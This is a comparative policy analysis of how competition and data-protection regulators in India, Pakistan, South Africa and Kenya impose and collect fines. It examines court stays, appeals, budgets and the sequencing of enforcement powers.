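Pakistan's Commission had the powers of a mature authority, but Mehta and Ghuman (2017) write in *Overcoming Challenges to Create Competition Culture in Small and Developing Countries* that it had been severely short of funds since its founding. Pakistani law obliges other regulators to contribute to its budget, but they had not been doing so. Despite this, the Commission also ran an active advocacy programme, including a consultative group of regulators and other bodies that met every quarter. An authority with full powers can evidently enforce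 the law while also doing the advocacy work that India's Commission did in its first years.

The lawsuits challenged the Commission's basic authority. According to ProPakistani's *CCP recovers Rs 360 million in penalties from pending cases* (2025), the Supreme Court of Pakistan had grouped 171 challenges to the Commission's mandate for a single hearing. Dalda Foods, a maker of cooking oil, disputed even the Commission's power to demand information and took its case to the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously that companies must comply. ProPakistani reported the ruling in July 2025, almost eighteen years after the Commission opened. A regulator needs very little capacity to demand documents, but a company that can pay lawyers may still delay the demand in court for years.

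### What the two authorities collected

The Competition Commission of India had announced fines of 20,350 crore rupees (about $2.3 billion; a crore is ten million) by 30 April 2025 and collected 1,824 crore, according to the Standing Committee on Finance's parliamentary report *Evolving Role of Competition Commission of India in the Economy* (2025). The ministry responsible for the Commission described this as a recovery rate of 99.2 per cent, which excludes the 18,512 crore that courts had suspended or struck down. With those fines included, the rate is 9 per cent.

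The ministry's top official gave the committee a breakdown, with slightly lower totals. Courts had stayed about 73 per cent of the money, suspending payment until they ruled on an appeal. They had set aside or sent back another 19 per cent. The Commission could demand the remaining 8 per cent, and it had collected nearly all of it.

Google paid 1,337 crore rupees, almost three quarters of the money collected, over the terms on which it let phone makers use Android. Its appeal was still before the Supreme Court, so the state may have to refund some of the money. Excluding that case, the Commission had collected about 486 crore out of 19,000 crore, or 2.6 per cent.

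The latest official figures are hardly better. A second parliamentary committee reported in July 2026 that 18,299 of 20,378 crore in announced fines had been stayed or quashed, according to a law firm's summary, Economic Laws Practice's *257th Report of the Rajya Sabha Committee on Subordinate Legislation* (2026). NDTV puts the fines of the last five financial years at 4,226 crore, which implies that the Commission announced about four fifths of the total before then, when it had the least experience of defending its decisions.

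India's Commission is small for a country of 1.4 billion people, with 113 of its 195 posts filled in March 2024. The office that investigates its cases had 13 staff for 41 posts in 2024–25, down from 23 staff two years earlier. The Commission has spent between 55 and 71 crore rupees a year since 2020, or roughly $7 million to $9 million. The government's grant fell from 180 crore in 2015–16 to 51 crore in 2024–25, and the Commission covered the gap with filing fees and interest. The ministry called this sufficient, but the finance committee disagreed.

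Pakistan was worse than India at collecting fines for a long time. The Competition Commission of Pakistan says that it recovered 200 million rupees in its first 17 years. Over much the same period, according to Profit's *The competition commission's competition*, 68 billion rupees in fines had become stuck in 559 court cases, so the commission had collected about 0.3 per cent of its fines. It then recovered 1.19 billion rupees in 2024 and 2025, including 933 million in 2025. That brings the share to roughly 2 per cent, close to India's rate excluding Google.

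### How a fine gets stuck

A stay reduces what a fine costs a company. India's appeal tribunal used to grant stays in return for a deposit of 10 per cent of the fine. Suppose a company is fined 100, deposits 10 and pays the remaining 90 ten years later. If the company can earn 12 per cent a year on its money, the fine costs it 39 in present value. A deposit of 25 raises the cost to 49. If the company must also pay 12 per cent compound interest on the unpaid part, delay saves it nothing. Interest therefore matters more than the deposit, but Indian courts have been reluctant to let the Commission charge it.

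The state-owned United India Insurance obtained a stay on a fine of 156.62 crore rupees for bid-rigging, and the tribunal later cut the fine to a hundredth of that. JSA's *Semi-Annual Competition Law Compendium 2025* (2026) reports that the insurer paid on 4 January 2017 and that the Commission billed it two weeks later for 14 months' interest, about a fifth of the reduced fine. The insurer replied that it could not be late in paying a fine that the tribunal had suspended. In another case, the Delhi High Court held that interest is due only if the Commission has sent a valid demand notice. The Supreme Court declined to interfere with that ruling in March 2026 but left the legal question open, according to Mondaq's *Competition Law Newsletter April 2026* (2026).

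Courts and tribunals have cancelled fines imposed by India's Competition Commission mostly for breaches of natural justice, the principle that a decision-maker must be impartial and give each side a fair hearing. The Commission decides as a group, and its membership can change between a hearing and the order. In a case against the national association of chemists, two of the five members who signed the order had joined more than six weeks after the hearing. The tribunal concluded that they had signed mechanically and voided the order on that ground (Conventus Law, 2015).

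Car makers challenged the Competition Commission of India in the Delhi High Court, arguing that seven members had heard part of the final arguments in their case but only three had signed the decision. They also pointed out that the telecom regulator, TRAI, had lost its power to judge disputes to a tribunal, while the Commission had kept its own. In 2019 the court struck down the chairperson's casting vote but let the Commission keep its power to judge disputes alongside its other functions.

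Companies that win on appeal do not always gain anything lasting. Economic Laws Practice's *Market Matters* (2025) describes a bid-rigging case over waste contracts in the city of Pune. The tribunal sent the case back in 2022 because the Commission had imposed the highest possible fine without letting the company argue against it. The Commission then held a hearing and confirmed the same fine in November 2025, so its omission delayed the case by more than three years.

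Long delays can also leave the evidence out of date. In a second case against the chemists' association, a court in Karnataka stopped the investigation from 2012 to 2022. The investigators reported in April 2024 that the law had been broken, but the Commission closed the case in June 2026. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' newsletter, *Indian Competition Law Roundup* (2026), the Commission found that the evidence dated mainly from 2009 to 2012 and did not prove that the practices had continued.

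A stay also remains in force while the tribunal that granted it is unable to sit. Pakistan's Competition Appellate Tribunal has gone long periods without enough members to hear cases, and companies with stays had no reason to object to the delay. Only the government can fill the seats, so an authority can go years without collecting fines because of vacancies.

### A cement cartel and a telephone cartel

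India's largest cartel case began in 2010 with a complaint from the Builders Association of India. In 2012 the Competition Commission of India fined eleven cement companies 6,317 crore rupees for fixing prices. That is almost a third of all the fines it has announced.

In December 2015 the tribunal set the fine aside without deciding whether there had been a cartel. Bloomberg BNA reported that the Commission's chairperson had signed the order imposing the fine without attending the hearing. The tribunal gave the Commission three months to decide the case again and, according to Legally India's *COMPAT's Cement Ruling*, ordered it to refund deposits of about 630 crore rupees. The Commission imposed the fine again in August 2016. Global Cement's *National Company Law Appellate Tribunal dismisses appeal by Indian cement producers* (2018) puts the new fine at $975 million and reports that the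 companies lost their appeal in July 2018.

The companies then appealed to the Supreme Court, which admitted the appeals that October. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court admits cement companies appeal against 6300 cr penalty* reports that the court stayed the penalty on condition that the companies deposit 10 per cent of it and undertake to pay 12 per cent annual interest on the rest if they lose. The appeals appear to be still pending. At simple interest, the amount owed on the unpaid part would by now have roughly doubled, so this stay is far less generous than most. But the court's registry holds the deposits, and the Commission has probably collected nothing from the cartel, which it first found proved fourteen years ago.

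There is also little sign that the fine changed the industry's habits. The Commission has since opened another investigation into alleged price-fixing by cement makers. Business Standard's *UltraTech moves Supreme Court against BAI's role in CCI cement cartel probe* (2026) reported that in November 2026 UltraTech, which was fined in the first case, asked the Supreme Court to keep the Builders Association out of the new one. The allegations are unproven, but a company that expected a quick and certain penalty would have less reason to spend years litigating over who may take part in an investigation.

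Pakistan's closest equivalent was a 2012 agreement among fourteen long-distance operators to send all incoming international calls through a single exchange, which ended competition between them for that traffic. The Commission fined them. The case was still in the Supreme Court in November 2025, but the Commission was already collecting the fines. Dawn's *Watchdog moves to recover fines from LDI firms* (2025) reports new payments of 19 million rupees from Multinet and 1.4 million from Voice Communications, and a total of 772 million recovered.

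Profit's *CCP recovers Rs. 20.4 million in ICH case* gives the same 772 million as the total penalties imposed. If Dawn is right, this case accounts for more than half of all the money the Commission has ever collected, but if Profit is right, the Commission may have recovered only a small part of the 772 million. An appeal does not block payment unless a court also grants a stay.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

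India has made several changes to its competition law since 2023. A company must now deposit 25 per cent of a fine before the tribunal will hear its appeal. The Competition Commission fined Meta 213 crore rupees over a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy. By April 2025 Meta had paid a quarter of the fine and owed another quarter. The tribunal upheld the whole fine in November 2025 but struck out a remedy on sharing user data for advertising.

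The Act also lets the Commission fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global turnover. Previously, the Supreme Court had allowed it to count only sales of the product concerned. The change means little for a purely Indian company with one product, but it may raise the ceiling a hundredfold for a multinational. Guidelines issued in 2024 set out how to calculate each fine. The Commission still starts from relevant sales, so global turnover serves mainly as an upper limit. It used this method in July 2026, when it fined HP's Indian subsidiary 12 crore rupees for rigging tenders for ink cartridges.

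In the expected-penalty formula, a higher ceiling raises only the announced fine, and it may lower the chance that the fine survives an appeal. The committee that reported in July 2026 asked the Commission to publish a detailed calculation in every order. This would probably help more than a higher ceiling, because an unexplained fine is easy to challenge. In 2016 the tribunal set aside one Indian fine partly because it found the fine "totally bereft of reasons".

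Settlements avoid appeals. The Commission issued its first settlement order in 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* (2026). A company can also offer commitments before the Commission reaches a finding. The airline IndiGo did so after it cancelled large numbers of flights in December 2025. It proposed free rebooking, capped fares during a disruption and a crisis team that would meet within 15 minutes. The Commission invited public comments on the offer in July 2026. If it accepts, passengers will have a remedy within a year or so of the cancellations. But companies that know how Indian fines fare in court may offer little, because they don't expect to lose much if they contest a case.

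Confessions also help, because a company that has supplied the evidence against itself has less to dispute on appeal. HP's Indian subsidiary reported its own bid-rigging in return for a lower fine. The Commission still fined it 127 crore rupees in the larger of its two cases, though HP could contest the amount.

Indian courts still overturn the Commission's fines. In spring 2026 the Supreme Court reversed a ₹202 crore fine on Amazon over its disclosures in a merger filing. On 31 July it upheld a ruling that had cancelled a ₹301 crore fine on the textile maker Grasim. Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds NCLAT Order Setting Aside ₹301 Crore Penalty* (2026) reports that the fine was cancelled on a familiar ground, a breach of natural justice. The Commission must hear the case again.

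Pakistan changed its practice more than its law. Since August 2023 its Commission has hired better lawyers and applied for early hearings, and it reports that courts have decided 434 of the 567 cases then pending. It seizes money directly from bank accounts, as it did with Reliance Paints and the state-owned Pakistan Steel Mills. The appeal tribunal has also begun to ask for substantial security when it grants a stay. In one case it required two drug distributors to provide a bank guarantee for half of their 40 million rupee fine and post-dated cheques for the rest. The tribunal later upheld the decision, and *CCP collects Rs40m fine in anti-competitive agreement case* (The News, 2026) reported that the Commission had collected the full amount.

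Even a fine that the state collects in full may be too small to deter. Under the illegal agreement, one distributor had paid the other 1.13 billion rupees to stay out of the market for three years, and the fine was about 3.5 per cent of that payment.

### Whether the slow start made a difference

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Formal powers at the start | Advocacy from 2003, cartels and abuse of dominance from 2009, mergers from 2011 | Full set from 2007 |
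| Resources | 113 of 195 posts filled in 2024; about 65 crore rupees spent in 2024–25 | Short of money from its founding |
| Large cartel case | Cement, 6,317 crore rupees | Telephone calls, at least 772 million rupees |
| Fate in court | Set aside, imposed again, upheld once, still under appeal | Still under appeal in late 2025 |
| Share of all fines collected | 9 per cent, or 2.6 per cent without Google | About 2 per cent |
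| Change in conduct | New investigation of cement makers | Unknown |

India's delay may have been useful because it let Parliament repair the Commission's legal design before the Commission had imposed any fines. Pakistan's Commission announced billions of rupees in fines while its mandate was in doubt, and many of its decisions could be invalidated together if the Supreme Court of Pakistan rules against that mandate. Despite the repairs, Indian companies were still challenging their Commission's structure in 2019. The Indian Commission told the committee that reported in 2026 that it now opens fewer cases on its own initiative to avoid appearing to be both investigator and judge, a problem that India's Supreme Court raised in 2005 and Parliament did not address. The ministry had given a different reason for the decline a year earlier, saying that there was less need for such cases after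 15 years of advocacy.

The Commission did not learn how to run a hearing during the delay. It made its most serious mistakes in the first years of enforcement, over matters as basic as who should sign an order. By then its trained staff had left, and promoting the law had given nobody practice in deciding cases under it. Delay can also result from obstruction. Bangladesh passed a competition law in 2012, but Mehta and Ghuman found five years later that its commission was still not working properly, largely because officials and big business had resisted it.

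Courts explain more of the results in both countries than sequencing does. Pakistan's Commission kept the same formal powers throughout, so its record is close to a before-and-after test. Once it pushed its cases to a decision in court, it collected about six times as much in two years as in the previous seventeen. These are the Commission's own figures, and a few old cases may account for much of the gain, but a change in sequencing could not have caused it. India's courts also left its Commission very little to collect, even though its powers were phased in.

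Market size probably accounts for most of the remaining gap between the two countries. Google has hundreds of millions of users in India to protect, and it paid while its appeal continued. Pakistan's Commission has received no payment on that scale from a foreign company. Both authorities also depend on routine political support. Each government decides whether its authority has a budget, members and a tribunal to hear appeals, and each has neglected at least one of these for years.

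A comparison of two countries cannot show what would have happened if either had started the opposite way. An advocacy period would be more likely to help if the authority kept the people it trained and had them practise on small cases with small fines. India's Commission had six years in which it could have written a one-page rule that only members who heard a case may sign the decision.

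## South Africa's Information Regulator

A lawsuit delayed India's Competition Commission. South Africa's data protection authority, the Information Regulator, was also slow to reach its first fine, but its law builds slow escalation into every case. Under the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), the Regulator normally has to order an organisation to correct a breach, and may fine it only if it fails to obey. This is close to an enforcement pyramid written into statute. By the end of August 2026 the Regulator had announced six fines totalling 10.8 million rand (roughly $600,000) and collected about 200,000 rand. It now wants the power to fine offenders without first ordering a correction.

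### Almost ten years from the law to the first fine

The Regulator came into existence in December 2016, when the president appointed its first members. The government brought the law into force in stages, an approach called phased commencement. Most duties on organisations took effect in July 2020, but the Regulator could not fine anyone until a year-long grace period ended on 1 July 2021.

Before its enforcement powers took effect, the Regulator used its guidance and registration powers, the two that need the least capacity. Its *Media Statements* page lists a 100-day countdown to the deadline and a guidance note on registering information officers, the people responsible for compliance in each organisation. But the Regulator was not ready to enforce when the countdown ended. In August 2022 it set up its Enforcement Committee, which examines cases before the Regulator issues an order. It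 issued its first enforcement notice under POPIA in May 2023 and its first fine in July 2023, two years after its enforcement powers took effect.

The lack of early fines damaged the Regulator's credibility. *Powers of the Information Regulator*, a note by the South African law firm Werksmans, reports that many organisations had expected large fines immediately. When none came, their anxiety turned into doubt about the Regulator's powers and its willingness to use them.

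### The steps before a fine

A typical case goes through these stages:

1. Someone complains, or the Regulator opens an assessment of an organisation on its own initiative.
2. The Enforcement Committee considers the evidence and sends findings and recommendations to the Regulator's members.
3. The members issue an enforcement notice with a deadline. The Department of Justice had 31 days. The South African Bureau of Standards, which suffered a ransomware attack in 2024, had 90 days to revise its policies and improve its security.
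4. The organisation can appeal to the High Court within 30 days.
5. If it misses the deadline, it commits an offence, and the Regulator can send an infringement notice with a fine of up to 10 million rand. A criminal conviction for the same offence can bring up to ten years in prison.
6. If it does not pay, the Regulator asks the High Court to turn the fine into a court order. The judge can reduce the sum.

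An organisation that complies at the third stage pays no fine for the original breach. The expected-penalty formula therefore needs another term, the chance that the organisation misses the deadline, which the organisation itself controls. By meeting the deadline, it can reduce its expected fine for a first breach to zero, however good the Regulator's investigators and lawyers are. The fine deters organisations from defying the Regulator, but gives them little reason to obey the law before the Regulator finds them.

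Complying with a notice may still be a burden, and for a small organisation it could be more trouble than a modest fine. In May 2026 the Regulator published a notice against a public college in Johannesburg that had failed to report an internal leak of personal information. According to Werksmans, the college had to apologise in writing and circulate the apology to all staff, discipline the employee responsible, notify the people affected, write a compliance plan and train its staff.

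### Six fines

BusinessTech's *Two departments nailed with R5 million fines in South Africa* (2026) lists five fines that the Regulator described at a briefing on 31 August 2026. *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a sixth, on the marketing firm FT Rams.

| Organisation | Announced fine (rand) | Collected fine (rand) | Status at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
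| Department of Justice | 5,000,000 | 0 | In dispute in court |
| Department of Basic Education | 5,000,000 | 0 | Set aside by the High Court; Regulator seeking to appeal |
| Blouberg municipality | 500,000 | 0 | Cut to 250,000 in court; Regulator trying to recover it |
| Electoral Commission | 100,000 | 100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | about 100,000 | about 100,000 | Paid |
| FT Rams Consulting | 100,000 | 0 | Regulator trying to recover it |
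| Total | 10,800,000 | about 200,000 | |

The Regulator has collected 1.9 per cent of the value of its fines, about the same share as Pakistan's Competition Commission. It collected money on two of the three smallest fines and none of the three largest. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if larger fines are more worth contesting.

The Regulator fined Lancet, a private medical laboratory company, for failing to notify the Regulator and the people affected about data breaches. This is among the easier offences to prove, because the evidence is a missing notification. Burger-Smidt (2026) reports in *South Africa's Information Regulator* that FT Rams had ignored an enforcement notice over direct marketing.

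The Justice case began with a ransomware attack in September 2021, in which the department lost about 1,200 files. The Regulator found the department's security inadequate and told it to review its monitoring and antivirus software. The Regulator heard nothing by the deadline and imposed the fine. More than three years later, the department had still not paid.

The Blouberg municipality put personal information about one employee on its website. It later took steps to remove the information but ignored both the Regulator's enforcement notice and its fine of R500,000, a tenth of what the Regulator demanded from a ministry that had lost 1,200 files. The Regulator went to the High Court in Polokwane, and in April 2026 the judge confirmed the fine but halved it because the breach affected only one person, the municipality had corrected it, and this was its first violation (Information Regulator,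 2026).

### The school results

The Regulator's worst defeat was over the publication of results from the matric, the final school examination, which South African newspapers have printed for generations. In January 2022 a court case about whether this was still lawful ended in an agreed order that let the papers continue publishing results by examination number, without pupils' names. The Regulator helped draft that order, according to Tolmay (2025), in *Information Regulator v Minister of Basic Education and Others*. In November 2022 it publicly commended the Department of Basic Education for complying with POPIA and obtaining pupils' consent.

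The Regulator had also been assessing the same practice since November 2021, and the department answered a draft report in January 2024. Ten months later the Regulator issued an enforcement notice. According to Daily Dispatch's *Court upholds public release of matric results using exam numbers* (2025), the notice required the department to keep the 2024 results out of the newspapers and let pupils get them from their schools or by secure text message. The department also had to get pupils' consent before publishing the 2025 results, and to redesign its examination numbers.

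The department appealed and did not comply. On 23 December 2024 the Regulator fined it 5 million rand, and in January the Regulator asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop publication. Judge Tolmay refused to hear the matter urgently, finding that the Regulator had created the urgency itself by taking ten months over the notice and issuing it in the department's busiest season. Tolmay added that there was no evidence that any pupil had complained or been harmed by publication.

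The full case came before three judges in October 2025. The Regulator argued that the numbers identified pupils because schools allocate them in sequence and seat pupils in the same order, so a pupil who remembered the seating could work out a neighbour's result. On 12 December the court rejected this argument and set aside the notice and the fine. Moonstone's *Matric results* reports that Judge Omphemetse Mooki called the argument "fanciful" and said that no empirical evidence supported it. According to a digest by the law firm Michalsons, the judges applied a test under which information is personal only if it identifies someone "without more", and the Regulator's theory required inside knowledge and a good memory.

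The Regulator also lost on procedure. The department had delivered its appeal about a week late, and the Regulator argued that no court could excuse this because the Act sets a 30-day limit and provides for no exceptions. The judges held that the power to excuse a late appeal was implied. On 3 June 2026, the High Court refused leave to appeal and ordered the Regulator to pay costs, including those of senior counsel (Moyo, 2026, *Information Regulator flunks matric results appeal*). It was the third costs order against the Regulator in this dispute. The Regulator has since applied directly to the Supreme Court of Appeal.

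The Regulator does have a reason to persist, because POPIA is a young law with few judgments. In *The Regulator to Study the Court Judgment* (2025), it repeated that court cases help to clarify what organisations must do. But it could have asked the court in 2022 whether an examination number is personal information. Instead, it told the judges that it would abide by their decision. It later tried to settle the question with a notice and a fine of 5 million rand, so when it lost the legal point, it also lost its joint largest sanction.

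### A small budget and a training ground

The Regulator had 110.8 million rand for 2024/25, about $6 million, and allocated 81.5 million to salaries. Its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan*, which reprints parts of the previous annual report, describes the resulting staff losses. The Regulator needs people who understand both law and technology, and private firms pay them more. Tlakula, its chairperson, calls the Regulator the training ground for the country's data privacy experts and names recruitment by private firms as a major cause of high turnover in the divisions that enforce the law. The Regulator keeps losing trained staff during enforcement, whereas India's Competition Commission lost its trained staff before enforcement began.

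Meanwhile, the Regulator's workload is growing. Organisations have reported more than 8,000 data breaches since July 2021, including 1,220 between April and August 2026. Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026) also reports more than 3,800 complaints in the past year. Not every breach report involves an offence, since a well-protected organisation can still be hacked, but the Regulator's staff still have to read them all. The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* page lists seven POPIA notices between May 2023 and May 2026. Even allowing for a few omissions, such as Blouberg's, the Regulator issued only a handful a year.

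The plan also lists weaknesses that lawyers could raise on appeal. Four years after the Regulator set up the Enforcement Committee, the committee still had no final rules of procedure for POPIA cases. The Regulator hopes to publish them by March 2027. It also had no policy for appointing outside lawyers. In 2024/25 it finalised all the committee's recommendations within the prescribed time, but its target for 2026/27 is only 40 per cent. Indian courts cancelled a fine because the wrong members had signed an order. South African courts have not yet cancelled a fine over the committee's procedure, but the Regulator has imposed few fines.

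The Regulator pays for litigation from the money left after salaries, which must also cover its other expenses. It spent 27.7 million rand on goods and services in 2024/25. The plan warns that lawsuits could deplete the budget and suggests settling some matters. An opponent with more money can therefore weaken the Regulator by appealing, even if the opponent expects to lose.

### The case for immediate fines

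At the August 2026 briefing, Tlakula said that "the weakness in POPIA is the grace period", meaning the deadline in each enforcement notice. She explained that public bodies tend to comply by the deadline, so the Regulator cannot fine them. Under the proposal, the Regulator could fine an organisation as soon as it found a breach, as data protection authorities in the European Union can. The Regulator also thinks that fines may be too low to deter repeat offenders. It plans to submit amendments to the justice minister by March 2027.

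The Regulator has not published a list of organisations that broke the law, corrected the breach and paid nothing, which would be the best evidence for the proposal. Its notices still give an idea of the size of the effect. Three of the seven notices on its page led to fines, on the two departments and FT Rams. The other four were issued to the police, the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem, WhatsApp and the Johannesburg college. WhatsApp settled, and the college's notice was only three months old at the time of the briefing. Immediate fines might therefore have added two or three cases. With so few notices, the main limit on the number of fines is how many investigations the Regulator can finish.

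The grace period caused little delay. In the Justice case, the enforcement notice came about twenty months after the attack, and the fine followed eight weeks later. The dispute over payment has since lasted more than three years. In the schools case, the Regulator issued the notice three years after starting its assessment, and the fine followed five weeks later.

Immediate fines would not have brought in the money either. Both departments missed their deadlines, so the grace period did not protect them. The education department won because the court found no breach, and it would have won against an immediate fine for the same reason. In Blouberg the judge reduced the fine partly because the municipality had corrected the problem and had no earlier violations. Those reasons would apply to many immediate fines, and the Regulator could no longer argue that the offender had ignored a direct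 order.

Tlakula's argument is stronger for organisations that the Regulator has never investigated. They know that a first breach will probably cost them no more than the repairs, and counts of past cases cannot show how many neglect security for that reason. Organisations reported 2,374 breaches in 2024/25, and the Regulator expects about 3,000 in 2026/27. Weak deterrence could explain the expected increase, but so could more attacks and the online reporting system that became compulsory in April 2025.

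The Regulator also enforces the Promotion of Access to Information Act, which offers a partial comparison because the Regulator cannot impose fines under it. The Act requires public bodies to file annual reports. The number that did so rose from 278 of 853 in 2023/24 to 358 the next year, and had reached 417 by 18 August 2026. Reminders and inspections may explain some of the increase. But about half of public bodies still did not file a routine report, which is weak support for relying on persuasion alone.

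In some cases, the Regulator can also already fine an organisation without first setting a deadline. In October 2026 it fined First National Bank (FNB), one of South Africa's four largest banks, 1 million rand and sent it an enforcement notice at the same time. Mzekandaba (2026), in *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation*, reports that a fault in the bank's app had exposed the details of 88 home loan applicants to 696 people. The fault exposed the account numbers of nine applicants, and mishandling account numbers can itself be an offence if the organisation should have foreseen serious harm. If the app had revealed only names and identity numbers, the Regulator would presumably have given the bank a deadline and no fine.

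An amendment could extend this exception to other serious breaches and to organisations that have already received an enforcement notice. First offenders with minor breaches would keep the chance to correct them, and the Regulator could save its litigation budget for cases where a judge is less likely to find the fine excessive.

### Fining the state

Public bodies received four of the six fines issued up to August 2026, and these made up 98 per cent of the total amount. They have paid 100,000 of the 10.6 million rand they were fined. The Regulator had good reasons to pursue them, because the state holds records that citizens cannot refuse to provide and, according to the Regulator, private organisations comply considerably better.

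A regulator has little leverage over a ministry, which cannot lose its licence or its customers. A fine largely moves money from one public account to another, and the officials responsible for the breach do not pay it. If they appeal, the state pays their lawyers. Companies might also appeal, as India's cement makers did, but their directors answer to owners who lose money from a fine.

The Justice Department was an especially awkward first target because the Regulator was a branch of it. The 2021 attack had also hit the Regulator's computer systems. In March 2024 the government listed the Regulator as a separate public entity, but two years later the Regulator was still moving out of the department and relied on some of its systems. Fining the department showed that the Regulator was not afraid of the government. But the Regulator's first large case was therefore against the body that handled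 its administration, and the department's minister will receive its request for stronger powers. India's telecom regulator had a similar problem when it challenged the government that licensed the industry.

The Regulator also had private companies it could consider fining. In March 2022 it said it was dissatisfied with how TransUnion, a credit bureau, had responded to a data breach and opened an assessment, but TransUnion was not listed as fined at the 2026 briefing. The Regulator got further with WhatsApp, though without a fine. It examined the company's new privacy policy in March 2021, issued an enforcement notice in April 2025 and then reached a settlement in which WhatsApp promised South African users clearer information. The process took over four years, but it is one of the few cases in which the Regulator got a multinational to commit to changing its conduct.

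Of the two private companies fined in the table, Lancet paid and FT Rams did not, so these cases don't prove that private companies are easier to enforce against. FNB will be a better test. It has a reputation to protect among its customers and far more money than the Regulator to spend on an appeal. The Regulator also has a simpler case than it had against the education department, because it can connect an account number with its owner without a theory about seating plans.

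## Kenya's data protection commissioner

Kenya's data protection authority imposed its first fine two years after it opened, whereas South Africa's took more than six. The Kenyan authority started with registration and complaints, which a handful of people could manage, and has since decided hundreds of small cases. Its fines are low and it has collected little of them. It can also order offenders to compensate the people they harmed, which it now does far more often than it imposes fines.

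### Registration first

Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 2019, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) opened in November 2020 under its first commissioner, Immaculate Kassait. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) describes three sets of regulations that followed in 2021: one on the duties of organisations that handle personal data, one on the register they must join, and one on complaints and enforcement. By law, the office has 90 days to deal with a complaint.

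The office had ten employees in 2021. King'ori and Dorwart (2022), in *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent*, report that the government had approved 92 posts and that the office forecast a funding gap of 76 per cent. Its first strategic plan was to encourage organisations to regulate themselves and to enforce only when necessary, much like the base of the enforcement pyramid. Companies and public bodies did not take the office very seriously at first. Kassait recalled that some of them answered its early letters by asking, "Who are you?" (allAfrica, *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure*, 2026).

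The office has since built up its register, though more slowly than it planned. Its annual report, published with the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, records 6,965 registrations in the year to June 2025, against a target of 10,000. The commissioner's office blamed applicants who were slow to answer its queries. *Kenya's Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC's 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025) gives a total of only 7,223 for the office's first years, so the annual figure probably includes renewals.

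The office issued its first fine in December 2022, against Oppo Kenya, part of a Chinese phone maker. The company had used someone's photo on Instagram without consent and then failed to comply with an enforcement notice. The office fined it 5 million shillings (about $41,000), the maximum, according to ODPC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). As in South Africa, the regulator imposed the fine for defying an order. The case was easy to prove, and the company was well known.

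### The digital lenders

Complaints then led the office to investigate digital lenders. Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps, and some lenders pursued late borrowers by harassing the borrowers' phone contacts. Juma and Faturoti report that the office received more than 1,000 complaints and admitted 555, of which 54 per cent, or about 300, concerned digital lenders. It audited 40 lenders and issued at least three penalty notices (its term for fines) and five enforcement notices.

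This was a sensible use of a small staff. The complainants had the threatening messages on their own phones, so the office did not need engineers to prove that a lender had contacted them. Lenders still waiting for approval also had reason to avoid a published finding, as well as the fine. The authorities had approved at least 32 of the more than 400 that applied.

The office's best-known target was the lender Mulla Pride, which it fined 2.975 million shillings. Juma and Faturoti link the fine to six complaints that arrived between 29 September and 7 November 2023, from people the company had bombarded with calls and texts about other people's loans. But the office's awards entry lists a September 2023 fine of exactly that amount on an unnamed digital lender. If that was Mulla Pride, the six complaints came after the fine. They may have been about earlier calls, but they don't suggest that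 the fine quickly ended the harassment.

### Whichever is lower

The office can fine an organisation up to 5 million shillings or 1 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Two invented companies show the effect:

| | Small lender | Large phone company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover (shillings) | 20 million | 100 billion |
| 1 per cent of turnover | 200,000 | 1 billion |
| Maximum fine | 200,000 | 5 million |
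| Maximum fine as a share of turnover | 1% | 0.005% |
| Maximum if the law said "whichever is higher" | 5 million (25% of turnover) | 1 billion (1% of turnover) |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million shillings, or about $4 million. The maximum penalty rises with turnover up to that point and is 5 million shillings for every larger company.

Juma and Faturoti suggest that Parliament may have wanted to spare small businesses, but they object that the wording favours large ones, which can treat a fine as an operating cost. The law could protect small companies without favouring large ones. Nigeria's law sets a fixed maximum fine for smaller organisations, while the maximum for important ones is the higher of a fixed sum and 2 per cent of revenue. Juma and Faturoti also propose a daily fine for continuing breaches, which would help even if the cap stayed the same.

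Kenya's rules have been described as vague about how to assess turnover, which could cause trouble on appeal. In September 2023 the commissioner's office fined a school 4.5 million shillings. Under the limit of 1 per cent of turnover, the school would need a turnover of at least 450 million shillings, about $3 million at the time. A few private schools may earn that much, but most would have a good argument that such a fine was unlawful.

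### Orders and collections

The office's cumulative totals show how its enforcement has changed. Those for January 2026 come from Dawan Africa's *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026):

| Total since the office opened | 31 May 2025 | January 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 7,611 | 9,061 | 1,450 |
| Determinations (formal decisions on complaints) | 247 | 357 | 110 |
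| Enforcement notices | 112 | 134 | 22 |
| Fines | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Compensation orders | 134 | 184 | 50 |
| Cases settled by mediation or negotiation | 52 | 84 | 32 |

In about eight months the office ordered compensation 50 times and imposed one fine. The sums are modest. Its 51 determinations in 2024 averaged about 522,000 shillings, or roughly 27 million in total, according to TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Data Protection Crackdown*. Nation's *Ferdinand Omanyala among Kenyans awarded millions for data protection breach in 2025* puts the compensation awarded in 2025 at more than 30 million shillings, or about $230,000.

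The office says that it had resolved 7,497 of its 7,611 complaints by the end of May 2025, a high rate under a 90-day limit. Only 247 complaints had led to a determination and 52 to a settlement, so the office must have closed the other 96 per cent of resolved complaints another way, such as by deciding that they fell outside its mandate. The resolution rate therefore shows that the office processes the complaints it receives, but is a poor measure of how often it finds a breach.

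In the year to June 2025 the office issued 101 determinations, 53 enforcement notices and seven fines. Another table in the same annual report gives 16 notices and 20 fines. The figure of 20 fines looks like the total since 2022.

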